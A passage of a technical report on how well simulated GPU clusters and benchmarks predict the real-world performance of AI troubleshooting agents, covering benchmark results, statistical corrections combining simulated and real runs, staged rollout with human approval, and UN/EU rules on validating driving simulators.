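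Familiar kinds of fault also seem harder to find in larger systems. In DataTrace, GPT-5 named the right component in all ten runs on each of two small projects, and in six of ten on a larger warehouse project. On ten databases expanded into full pipelines, it succeeded in 43% of 86 runs. On copies of real company pipelines with 24 to 100 processing steps, it solved none of 34 cases, while GPT-5 mini solved two.

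The faults, tools and amount of background material changed along with the size, so the researchers can't attribute the whole decline to size. GPT-5 also answered on the company pipelines after looking at, on average, only 4% of the evidence the researchers considered necessary. Different instructions might have made it look further. Still, a tester who had seen only the perfect scores on the small projects would have had no warning of the decline.

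### Restricted access in production

Complete access is the easiest of the four advantages to remove from a simulated cluster, and a study of real database incidents suggests that access matters. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, followed Claude Code through eight incidents over ten days in a system that sends marketing messages. The agent could read all the code and run every test on the development system. On the production system, it could search only some logs because others required a login it didn't have, and a person had to run its database queries.

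Five of the incidents arose only when many processes ran at once. In all five, the agent began with a wrong diagnosis or a repair that failed. Its first repair fixed two of the other three incidents and relieved only the symptom in the third.

One of the five involved a deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. The database's log listed the transactions and locks involved, but the agent could see only the application's log, which had cut the message short. Unable to remove the cause, the agent added code to retry after a deadlock, but that code discarded unsaved work.

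In another incident, messages were going out too slowly, and the agent worked through six wrong explanations. The cause was a setting that let the system retry only five groups of messages at a time. The agent could have read this setting in a configuration file, but it had no live measurements showing that the system was reaching the limit.

Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did. The agent lacked access in all five of these incidents and made a reasoning error in four, so the two counts differ by only one incident. Pinto also directed the agent and classified the incidents alone. About 79% of the requests went to a DeepSeek model that the company preferred for its cost, and a stronger model might have made fewer reasoning errors. The study does show that lack of access and poor reasoning can make each other worse, since the agent holds on to a wrong theory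 longer when it can't check it. Testing a theory by changing the production software required a release process that took at least twelve minutes.

The incidents also weaken the argument that the same software can run in both test and production. The company's test copy of its system ran an older version and lacked the heavy simultaneous traffic that caused the deadlocks.

DataTrace withheld detailed logs from GPT-5 but still described the symptom precisely, and accuracy barely changed, from 43% to 42%. In a second experiment, with GPT-5 mini, it also replaced the description with a general category, and accuracy fell from 35% to 10%. The comparison is rough because the models differed and GPT-5 mini had only 20 runs in each condition, but it suggests that a precise description of the symptom can make up for missing logs. An operator's first alert may say only that a job is slow, so a simulated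 incident should begin with an equally vague alert.

A cluster tester can measure the effect of access by running each incident twice, once with full access and once with the permissions the agent would have in production. The score from the restricted run is the better forecast of performance in production. The difference between the two scores indicates how much an operator might gain by giving the agent more of its telemetry.

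### Agents tuned to one environment

Huang and colleagues tested four language models on two public benchmarks, and their results bear on the argument that a general agent is not tuned to any one simulator. In RCAEval, testers injected faults into three demonstration applications. OpenRCA contains cases from three companies' software, which Huang and colleagues describe as real-world.

Each model ran inside a general coding agent, either Codex or Claude Code, and also inside RCA-Agent, an agent built for OpenRCA. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the first answer was completely right. The test sets were small, with 54 injected cases and about 67 from OpenRCA.

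| Language model | General agent, injected faults | General agent, OpenRCA | RCA-Agent, injected faults | RCA-Agent, OpenRCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.4% | 44.9% | 1.9% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.3% | 46.1% | 11.1% | 36.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.8% | 25.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20.4% | 20.2% | 1.9% | 28.0% |
| Average | 38.0% | 34.3% | 5.1% | 30.8% |

The general agents scored about the same on both benchmarks, and only GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 swapped ranks. RCA-Agent scored six times as high on OpenRCA, the benchmark it was designed for, as on the injected faults. With DeepSeek-V4, the general agent was far ahead of RCA-Agent on the injected faults, but RCA-Agent led by about eight points on OpenRCA. Tuning may therefore have caused a ranking error, though with so few cases the eight-point lead could be chance.

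RCA-Agent was tuned to the company data, so its score on injected faults understated its ability. An agent tuned to a simulated cluster would instead score high in simulation and lower on the real cluster. The comparison supports the view that general agents are less sensitive to a change of environment than tuned ones.

The general agents' scores on the two benchmarks may still be close by coincidence, because the benchmarks use different applications and faults. GPT-5.5 with Codex solved 57% of the cases from one OpenRCA company and 23% of those from another. This 34-point difference is much larger than the average gap between the two benchmarks.

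Two training experiments in DataTrace suggest that practice on particular faults makes a model better at those faults, even in unfamiliar pipelines, but no better at finding faults in general. In the first, Qwen3-30B practised on renamed columns in an online shop's pipeline. Its accuracy on the same fault then rose from 85% to 100% in one unfamiliar pipeline and from 95% to 99% in another. In the second, six rounds of practice raised the model's accuracy within the training programme from 90% to 99%, but it scored 3.9% on the benchmark's fixed set of nine fault types both with and without this practice. If developers have tuned an agent on a simulated cluster, testers should therefore hold back whole fault types as well as individual incidents.

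### Public benchmarks and a company's own incidents

Huang and colleagues also tested agents on 88 confirmed problems that occurred while a company was changing its software. On-call engineers had supplied the correct answers. Some agents worked alone, and others used OpsHarness, a software layer that stores lessons and analysis methods from earlier diagnoses. OpsHarness keeps a new lesson only if it improves results on the incidents it came from and doesn't worsen results on others.

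Two of the models allow a rough comparison between the public benchmarks and the company's incidents.

| Language model | Agent alone, public benchmarks | Agent alone, company | With OpsHarness, public benchmarks | With OpsHarness, company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 46% | 23% | 66% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 20% | 12% | 48% | 57% |

Agents without OpsHarness did worse on the company's incidents than on the public benchmarks, averaging 24% compared with 36% across all the models tested. Agents with OpsHarness did better on the company's incidents, averaging 74% compared with 59%. GLM-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4 in every column.

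The public benchmark and company results are not strictly matched. The models ran inside Codex on the public benchmarks, while the company figures in the table come from another general agent, OpenCode. The overall averages also cover different mixes of models. Huang and colleagues usually let OpsHarness learn from the first 80% of incidents and tested it on the last 20%, which would leave only about 18 company incidents for the test. Nobody recreated the company incidents by injection, so the drop for the agents working alone may reflect harder incidents or an unfamiliar agent program rather than the change from injected to real faults.

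OpsHarness had learned from the same company's earlier incidents before it was tested on the last ones, so its 74% reflects experience with one system. In one case from the public data, an agent without such experience blamed a network error counter because it had jumped the most. That counter was always erratic under load, and the real cause was a smaller rise in a container's CPU use.

A simulated cluster can't give an agent this kind of local knowledge unless the tester reproduces the real cluster's recurring behavior. An agent coming from the simulator may therefore do worse in its first weeks on the real cluster than later, and a fair comparison should give it the same notes in the simulator and on the real cluster. Notes can also lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues let OpsHarness keep lessons without checking them, its accuracy over the last part of a series of incidents was 33%,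 compared with 43% for a version that learned nothing and 83% for the version that checked its lessons.

### GPU servers and methods built for web services

In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether diagnosis methods carry over to GPU systems by trying 24 of them on servers that answered chat requests with a language model. Most of the methods came from work on ordinary web services, one picked its answers at random, and none was a language-model agent. The system ran on rented machines with one A100 GPU each, and four copies of the model shared the requests.

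The researchers injected each of four faults ten times into each of three of the worker programs, for 120 injections. Each method then had to pick the faulty component from six candidates. The table shows how often the first choice was right for four of the methods.

| Method | Overloaded processor | Memory leak | Network delay | Slowed GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
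| CIRCA | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| MM-BARO | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| Granger-RW | 33% | 33% | 33% | 37% |

Granger-RW had the best result on the slowed GPU, at 37%. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, and always blaming the same worker would be right 33% of the time, because each worker received a third of the faults. Granger-RW therefore gave one more correct answer in 30 than always blaming the same worker would.

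Gaps in the telemetry explain most of NSigma's drop from 100% to 17% on GPU faults, so the drop is not clear evidence of a failure to transfer. The researchers slowed the GPU by cutting its power limit from 300 to 150 watts. The model then answered more slowly, but the readings for GPU use and GPU memory didn't change. A reading of the GPU's power or clock speed would probably have shown the fault. As with Pinto's truncated deadlock report, the decisive evidence existed in the system, but the diagnosis methods didn't receive it.

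The experiment also shows that real software on real GPUs doesn't guarantee realistic faults. The injected memory leak often made the worker program crash, so memory use fell at first instead of rising. The network delay also affected the programs that collected telemetry, and the researchers often had to restart the system by hand.

In this serving system, each of the four GPUs handled its own requests, so a slow one didn't hold up the others, as it would have in synchronous training. Diagnostic methods that failed on the serving system might therefore do even worse on a training job, though better GPU readings could make up for this.

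### Questions from real incidents

Testers can avoid injected faults by building a test from past incidents. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions about 63 real incidents at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Engineers there share charts of measurements in a chat while they work on an incident. The researchers collected the data behind these charts, 142 sets averaging about 38,000 data points each. A language model that could read the engineers' discussion drafted the questions and answers, and people checked them against the incident records.

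The easiest questions are whether a chart shows anything unusual. Harder ones are when the disturbance began, how large it was or what kind it was. The hardest are whether disturbances in two charts are related and which came first. GPT-5 answered 62.7% correctly, at least 17 percentage points more than simple baselines such as random choice.

Human experts made different mistakes from the model. A hypothetical perfect judge who always picked the better of the two answers would have reached 87.2%, which suggests that an engineer and a model could usefully check each other.

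ARFBench shows that reading real telemetry is still hard for a strong general model, even when an engineer has already picked out the relevant charts. Some sets of measurements had too many separate lines to plot or fit easily into a model's input, a problem that a small simulated cluster may never cause. But the 62.7% result doesn't measure the transfer gap, because there is no matching set of questions about injected faults. The test also doesn't require an agent to repair anything or choose what to inspect.

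A cluster tester could ask the same types of question about telemetry from a simulated cluster, and have several models answer both the simulated and the real sets. If a model correctly identifies when disturbances occurred in the simulated telemetry but often gets this wrong in the real telemetry, the injected faults probably start too abruptly. The comparison would need no GPU time on the real cluster, because the real telemetry is already stored.

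### Evidence from training clusters

Reports from real training clusters describe agents at work but don't compare them with simulated results. *ARGUS* (2026) presents a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs. The system detects anomalies and suggests their source, but engineers still confirm the root cause. Its developers are testing agents to take over the next steps of the investigation. In their preliminary experience, agents cut the average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few minutes. Operators would also need to know the error rate, because a faster diagnosis saves GPU time only if it is correct.

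*SIGMA* (2025) describes a team of three agents that looks for faulty machines in live training jobs. Healthy machines in a synchronous job produce similar readings, so the agents suspect any machine that differs from the rest. This method should work well on a simulated cluster, where one uniform job runs on a few machines and a faulty one stands out. It would probably work less well on the 60-server storage bottleneck, which may have slowed all the servers alike. Tests that inject only single-machine faults would not reveal this weakness.

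Salpekar and colleagues came closest to a test on real training hardware when they injected hangs at Meta. But the tool that diagnosed the hangs wasn't a language-model agent, and its success with them is weak evidence of how an agent would handle silent numerical errors.

On present evidence, an operator can expect a simulated cluster to separate strong general agents from weak ones. Ranking agents more closely or forecasting their success rate requires real incidents from the operator's own cluster, and larger clusters produce these faster. From Detection to Recovery analyzed ten identified GPU failures from 55 days of measurements on a 504-GPU cluster. At that rate, collecting 50 would take about nine months. On Meta's 100,000 GPUs, 50 failures of all kinds would occur in 15 hours.

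## Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

An operator that can do only a few dozen real runs can learn more from them by repeating the same incidents in simulation and adding many purely simulated runs. With the larger set, the operator can better judge whether the few incidents tested on real hardware happened to be easy or hard, and correct the real average accordingly.

### Deriving the correction

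Suppose a tester draws n incidents at random, and the agent attempts each one once in simulation and once on the real cluster. The agent also attempts N other incidents from the same population, in simulation only. The estimate of its real success rate is:

estimate = R̄ − b × (S̄ₙ − S̄_N)

R̄ is the agent's real success rate on the paired incidents, S̄ₙ is its simulated success rate on the same incidents, and S̄_N is its simulated success rate on the large set. If the agent scores 75% in simulation on the paired incidents and 70% on the large set, the paired incidents were probably a little easier than usual. R̄ is then probably a little too high, and the formula lowers it.

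A simulator that is too easy doesn't bias this estimate. If it adds 20 points to every score, the 20 points appear in both simulated averages and cancel. As long as both sets come from the same population, the correction is zero on average for any fixed weight b. The weight affects only the variance, which is:

variance = (1/n) × [Var(R) − 2b Cov(R, S) + b² Var(S)] + (b²/N) × Var(S)

R and S are the real and simulated scores on one incident. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest variance:

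best b = N/(N + n) × Cov(R, S)/Var(S)

smallest variance = Var(R)/n × [1 − ρ² N/(N + n)]

Var(R)/n is the variance from the real runs alone, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the agent's simulated and real scores across incidents. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for robots and self-driving cars. Dividing n by the expression in square brackets gives the number of real runs needed to reach the same variance without simulation.

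### An example with 40 paired incidents

In an invented example, an agent solves 70% of 1,000 simulated incidents. The tester also has 40 paired incidents, with these results:

| | Solved on the real cluster | Not solved on the real cluster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in simulation | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Not solved in simulation | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The covariance is 18/40 − 0.70 × 0.50, or 0.10. The variances are 0.21 for the simulated scores and 0.25 for the real ones, so ρ = 0.10/√(0.21 × 0.25), or 0.44, and the best weight is 0.46.

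Both simulated averages are 70%, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 50%. If the agent had solved 65% of the large set, the estimate would be 50 − 0.46 × 5, or 47.7%.

The variance falls by 18%, so the 40 real runs give as precise an estimate as about 49 would without simulation. The 95% margin of error shrinks from 15.5 points to 14.0. At Amazon's price, the nine half-hour runs saved would have cost about $27,500 on 1,024 GPUs or $1,700 on 64. More simulation would hardly help. With 100 simulated incidents instead of 1,000, the estimate would be as precise as one from 46 real runs alone, and with a million the equivalent would still be 49.

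At a correlation of 0.9, the same 40 runs would give an estimate as precise as about 181 real runs alone, but this agent could not reach that correlation while solving 70% of incidents in simulation and 50% in reality. Even if it had solved all 20 of its real successes in simulation too, the correlation would be 0.65 and the runs would be equivalent to 68. A correlation of 0.9 would require something like 20 successes in each system, with 19 in common. When the score is simply success or failure, a large gap between the two success rates therefore leaves the estimate unbiased but limits how many real runs the simulation can replace.

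The savings are uncertain. With 40 pairs, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.44 runs from about 0.14 to 0.66, so the 40 real runs could be as informative as anywhere from 41 to 69 real runs without simulation.

A poorly chosen weight can make the estimate worse than no correction. With a weight of 1, the 40 runs in the example would give an estimate only as precise as 37 uncorrected runs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that estimating the weight from the same few pairs also adds error, so the correction helps only when the correlation exceeds a minimum. For normally distributed scores and a very large simulated set, that minimum is about 0.16 with 40 pairs. If the true correlation is zero, real runs alone always give a better estimate.

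### Correlation across incidents

The ρ in the formula is a correlation across incidents for a single agent. The correlations used earlier to judge whether a simulator ranks agents correctly compare agents' average scores, so using one of them as ρ would be a mistake. A simulator could rank eight agents perfectly without predicting which incidents any of them will solve. Its correlation across agents might then be close to 1, but adding simulated runs would make the estimate no more precise than the 40 real runs alone.

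An agent's inconsistency also limits the correlation. If it had a 50% chance of solving every incident, two runs on the same real cluster would agree only by chance, and so would a real run and a perfect simulation. Averaging several simulated attempts at each incident removes some of this noise, but the single real attempt remains noisy. Five attempts at the same incident should still count as one incident in n and N.

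### SureSim and its savings on a robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, a method of this kind. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few reliable measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain.

The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single image. They tested how well one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects. The real arm attempted the task with each object from five starting positions and got partial credit for a grasp. In simulation, the arm attempted it from 20 slightly different starts around each of those positions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

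They repeatedly drew 60 objects as the paired set and added as many as 700 simulated objects from a public collection. The correlation averaged 0.72. The 90% confidence interval for the policy's score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real tests alone, and SureSim needed over 25% fewer real tests. The formula above, with the best weight, predicts a saving of about 48%. The actual saving was probably smaller because SureSim fixes its weight at N/(N + n), close to 1, and because its intervals are built to hold even for small samples.

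The second policy, a version of π₀ fine-tuned on seven objects, had a correlation of 0.59, and SureSim saved over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest of its four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and adding simulations gave no benefit. Much of the simulator's usefulness had come from distinguishing hard starting positions from easy ones. A simulated cluster may likewise predict that silent errors are harder than crashes without predicting which crashes an agent will solve.

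The extra simulated objects came from a different, public collection, filtered to resemble the real ones, so the two sets were only roughly from the same population. If the public objects were harder to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too low, and the confidence interval would not account for that error.

### Other robot and driving results

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) checked such estimates against a larger real test in its robot benchmark. Two policies had to grasp a character-shaped object. Each policy had 1,000 simulated runs, three sets of 20 paired runs, and 300 further real runs as a reference.

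| Policy | Real runs alone, by set | Corrected estimate, by set | 300 real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π₀ | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The corrected estimates varied much less from set to set. The standard deviation fell from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π₀.₅ and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π₀. For π₀.₅, a drop that large would normally require a correlation of about 0.98, so luck probably contributed. The averages did not get closer to the reference for either policy. The experiment is evidence that the correction reduces variation, but three sets per policy are too few to show by how much.

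Measured quantities can reduce the number of real runs needed by much more than success rates can. In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues reconstructed real drives in a simulator and compared how close the car came to other vehicles in each version. At intersections, the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. The 138 paired drives gave an estimate as precise as about 807 real drives would have given alone. A cluster tester might do better comparing minutes of lost training time than successes and failures.

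The same method barely helped with a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07. The researchers then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a program that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6%, partly because those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate.

Testers cannot always pair a real run with an exact simulation of it. They may not know everything that was happening on a real cluster during an incident, just as a robot tester may not know exactly where a block was. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the paired simulation with a learned predictor. The predictor can train on results from other simulators or earlier versions of a policy, and a few real runs of the current version then correct it. The largest reduction in variance was 38.4%, but that experiment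 used a detailed driving simulation in place of the real world.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing simulated and real runs by having an imaginary gambler bet against each possible success rate. The gambler starts with one unit of money and uses the simulators to decide how much to stake before each real run. Against a claimed rate of 70%, one possible bet multiplies the money by 1.7 if the agent fails and by 0.7 if it succeeds. If the claim is true, the money stays the same on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Six failures in a row would bring it to about 24, so the tester could reject the claim. The confidence interval consists of the rates that the tester does not reject.

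This interval stays valid no matter how bad the simulators are, and the tester can stop at any time. Chen and Weng report intervals 51.6% narrower on average than those of existing methods, though only about 10% narrower in the first ten runs. Those averages exclude SureSim, so they don't show which method an operator with good pairs should use.

### Which incidents to run on the real cluster

The correction requires paired incidents drawn from the population the operator cares about. Operators may be tempted to choose easy incidents for the real cluster because they are quick and safe. Suppose half of all incidents are easy and half are hard, with these success rates:

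| Incidents | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% |
| Hard | 50% | 20% |
| All | 70% | 50% |

If all 40 paired incidents are easy, the real average will be about 80%, and the simulated average will be 90% on the pairs and 70% on the large set. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 80 − (90 − 70), or 60%, which is still 10 points too high. A weight of 0.46 gives 71%. The correction fails because the level gap is 10 points on easy incidents and 30 on hard ones, and the pairs include no hard incidents. Running more easy pairs would narrow the interval but would not correct the estimate.

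In *Sim2Val*, Luo and colleagues warn that real driving data often has the opposite bias, because developers collect interesting or dangerous situations. The tester can avoid both problems by drawing incidents at random within each class, applying the correction to each class separately, and weighting the results by how common the classes are. In *Beyond Binary Success*, the benchmark platform chooses the paired set at random, so a developer can't pick favourable cases. Other methods, such as the one in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), choose each real run for the information it will add. This can also save runs, but the tester can't treat them as a random sample.

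The agent must also be the same version in every run, including its language model, instructions and tools. If a developer updates the model after the simulated runs, the pairs mix results from two agents. Results from the old version can still help train a predictor, as in *X4Val*, but the final correction needs real runs of the new version.

Finally, the incidents must be independent. A thousand simulated incidents made by adding noise to 50 recordings contain much less information than a thousand separate faults. On the real cluster, 20 job failures caused by one bad switch are closer to one incident than to 20.

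A separate paper on comparing robot policies, also called *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), notes that these combined methods don't address comparisons between two policies. The tester can adapt the formula by subtracting agent B's score from agent A's on each incident, both in simulation and on the real cluster, and using the differences as S and R. The tester should measure the correlation between the simulated and real differences directly, since simulation may predict each agent's scores without predicting the difference between them.

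### Testing in stages

Developers of self-driving cars usually introduce real components gradually. They first test the driving software entirely in simulation. Next, in hardware-in-the-loop testing, they connect the car's real onboard computer to simulated sensors, which can reveal delays and overloads. They then drive the complete car on a closed track, and finally on public roads with a safety driver. Each stage costs more and can do more damage than the one before, so it is much better to find a fault early.

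A cluster operator can follow a similar sequence. The criteria in this table are suggestions, and the operator should set the minimum success rates before testing starts.

| Stage | New element | Reason to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Diagnosis from recorded telemetry | The agent clearly beats fixed rules, and evidence supports its correct answers |
| Small live system | Repairs and their side effects | The whole interval for repair success is above the minimum, with no harmful action in 299 varied incidents |
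| A few real nodes | Real GPUs, drivers and access rules | The corrected success rate is above the minimum in each important class, and no new kind of harm appears |
| Supervised use on a real job | Natural incidents, other users and full scale | The agent proposes no harmful action in 299 incidents and still meets the minimum success rate |

By the earlier calculation, testers need 299 incidents to show that harm occurs in fewer than 1% of cases. At half an hour each, these would take about 150 hours on one small live system. Testers should reserve the real nodes and inject the faults themselves, so that a bad repair can't affect another team's job.

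During supervised use, an engineer approves each change before the agent makes it. The operator should record what the agent proposed before the engineer replied, and count a harmful proposal as harm even if the engineer blocked it. Otherwise the engineer's skill would make the agent look safer than it is. The operator can also save the telemetry from each incident and replay it to the same agent, which produces new pairs for diagnosis with little extra work.

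A small operator may be unable to meet the last criterion. At the rate of GPU failures on the 504-GPU cluster described earlier, collecting 299 incidents would take about four and a half years. The operator could let the agent diagnose faults and perform harmless checks on its own, but require an engineer's approval for anything that stops a job or deletes data.

Failing a stage shouldn't automatically rule an agent out. A strict rule would have rejected the model car's camera network, which completed the hard course in every real run but failed it in simulation, probably because the simulated images were unrealistic. Before rejecting an agent, the tester should check whether the failure came from a simulation artifact and, if it is safe, run a few real incidents of the same kind.

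Failures at a later stage can also reveal what an earlier stage lacks. *Physical AI* describes a robot that fails to open a drawer at a customer's site. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, but the simulated robot opens the drawer easily, so the simulator is missing whatever made the real drawer difficult. They screen a retrained policy in simulation, then test it on other real drawers at that site and elsewhere. If an agent fails on a real storage bottleneck but solves the simulated copy, the operator should likewise correct the copy before using it to approve the next version. That version then starts again at the snapshot stage.

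## Stating what a simulator is valid for

A simulated cluster may be good enough for one use and not for another, so anyone who relies on its scores needs a written account of which uses those scores are valid for. Car makers who want regulators to accept simulated tests of a self-driving car must write such an account, which regulators call a credibility assessment. In it, they argue that the simulator is accurate enough for one stated use.

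### The UN and EU rules

The UN developed the idea in guidance on its "new assessment and test method" for automated driving. As Siemens describes it, assessors examine the simulation models, how well their results carry over to the real world, and how the manufacturer manages the models. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) is the parent organization of the forum that writes international vehicle regulations. In July 2024, its draft *ADS* (2024) reworked the UN's safety guidelines into provisions on virtual testing for binding rules.

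That forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 in two votes. In one, it adopted UN Regulation No. 185 (official text ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137) under a 1958 agreement whose member countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China have not joined that agreement, but they voted for matching rules under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The official text of this second version, a global technical regulation, is ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139 with the changes in WP.29-199-08, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). An official of the forum expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

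UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. One of the last amendments, listed by UNECE, requires them to document the scope and identify the limitations of each simulation toolchain, the set of programs that together produce the simulation. But simulation is only part of the evidence. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its overall safety argument and the monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass marks. A document explaining what evidence manufacturers should supply was still a draft in spring 2026, and UNECE expected a revised version in September (*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

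The EU has detailed rules on simulated evidence in Annex III, Part 4 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for cars that park themselves but left Part 4 unchanged.

### What a manufacturer has to document

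Part 4 begins with rules for managing the simulator. The manufacturer must keep every version that produced certification data, trace each result to its version and set-up, and record what changed between releases. It must also show that the people who validate and use the simulator have the right training. If the simulator has random elements, the manufacturer must report how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly. Among simulated clusters, only snapshot replay comes close to exact repetition, and even there an agent built on a language model may make different queries each time.

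The manufacturer must then justify its simplifying assumptions, list the scenarios it used for validation with the limits of each parameter, and explain why the remaining difference from reality is acceptable for the test's purpose. The scrutiny a tool needs ranges from none to a full assessment, depending on how badly people could get hurt and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system.

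Verification checks whether the simulator correctly carries out its own design. The manufacturer looks for programming errors, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and searches widely for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. It also varies the inputs slightly to see which affect the results most. A simulator can pass these checks and still be wrong about the world. For example, if its designers specified that every job restarts in five seconds, a simulated cluster that does so can pass verification even if real jobs take longer.

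Validation compares the simulator with physical tests. The manufacturer chooses the measures, such as detection rate, speed over time or the moment the car starts to brake, and decides how closely the results must agree. The regulation sets no minimum, so a manufacturer could choose an easy target, but it would have to defend that choice to the approval authority, which assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. Simulated clusters have no such authority, so a buyer should ask who chose the target and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

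Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculates how much it could change the result. It may have to add a safety margin. Suppose a simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8 between tyres and road, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 50 km/h, the simulated car needs 12.3 metres to stop, but a real car on a road with a coefficient of 0.7 needs 14.0. The manufacturer should then accept a simulated stop only if the car has at least 1.8 metres to spare.

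The regulation distinguishes uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which better measurements can reduce, from natural variation, which they can't. On a cluster, a tester can measure how long a checkpoint takes to load, but demand on shared storage will still vary between incidents.

### A simulator compared with a test track

Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, describe how Volvo Cars checked one of its simulators. They ran the same version of the driving software in the simulator and in a real car on a test track, using three scenarios:

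- **Stationary car:** the test car approaches a stopped car at 70 km/h.
- **Cut-in:** the test car is travelling at 30 km/h when a car at 20 km/h moves into its lane and slows down.
- **Cut-out:** both cars are travelling at 55 km/h on a bend when the car in front leaves the lane, revealing a stationary car.

On the track, a soft dummy on a low, self-propelled platform served as the cutting-in or stationary car. The researchers drove each scenario five times and report results for all runs except one cut-out. They compared the distance to the obstacle, the car's speed and its forward acceleration over time, and also its sideways acceleration on the bend.

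They used Pearson correlation and a relative error. With mᵢ as the measured value at moment i and gᵢ as the simulated one, the relative error is:

relative error = √[mean of (mᵢ − gᵢ)²] / √[mean of mᵢ²]

They call an error below 10% excellent, 10% to 20% good, 20% to 30% fair, and anything higher poor. The table gives the lowest and highest relative error among the individual track runs.

| Signal | Stationary car | Cut-in | Cut-out |
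|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle | 5–17% | 13–17% | 8–44% |
| Speed | 4–5% | 2–3% | 4–9% |
| Forward acceleration | 15–19% | 21–23% | 21–37% |
| Sideways acceleration | not reported | not reported | 22–29% |

The correlations look much better. Of the 46 in the individual runs, 43 were at least 0.90. The lowest was 0.79, for distance in one cut-out run. That is still high on the researchers' scale, but the relative error of that signal in that run was 44%.

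Correlation is a weak test here because any two cars braking for the same obstacle will produce similar curves. In an invented example, the distance to an obstacle falls steadily from 60 metres to 0 for the real car, which just touches it, and from 65 metres to 5 for the simulated car. The correlation is exactly 1 and the relative error is 14%, which counts as "good", yet the simulated car never hits the obstacle. A safety test should therefore also compare the smallest distances and whether each car touched the obstacle.

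Averaging can also hide problems. When Fei and colleagues averaged the four cut-out runs before comparing them with the simulation, the distance error was 14%, although one of the runs was 44% off. They attribute the high errors to two runs that went less well on the track. That may be right, and it suggests that the variation between track runs would be a better yardstick than fixed bands, since a simulator can hardly match one real run more closely than another real run does. Cluster testers could likewise inject the same fault several times on real hardware to see how much the telemetry varies between repeats.

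The comparison also has a narrow scope. The researchers set the simulated car's speed to the average measured on the track and adjusted its sensor range until it detected obstacles at realistic distances. They argue that this only aligns the starting conditions and doesn't affect how the car responds afterwards, which is reasonable for testing decisions and braking. But the simulated sensors perfectly detected every visible object within range, so the study can't show whether the simulator predicts when a real car will fail to detect an object. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' later tests with a model car, perception errors caused the modular system's failures.

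### Validation far from the tested conditions

Manufacturers want simulators mainly for situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. In Volvo's cut-in, the two cars' speeds initially differed by only 10 km/h. A cut-in at motorway speed with a few metres to spare would be more useful to simulate, but repeating it on a track to check the simulator could destroy the car. A simulator may therefore have no evidence supporting it in the dangerous situations where it is most needed, even if it has good evidence for milder ones that could be tested on a track.

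The EU regulation requires manufacturers to choose enough validation scenarios that the toolchain "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validated scope. No finite set of tests can guarantee this. For example, a tyre's braking force rises almost in proportion to its slip until it nears the limit of its grip, and then levels off. A simulator fitted to gentle braking could match every test of gentle braking and still be badly wrong about emergency braking.

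Clusters have similar thresholds. For example, the storage bottleneck appeared only in jobs on about 60 servers, so a simulator that omitted it would still have matched every real test on two to four servers.

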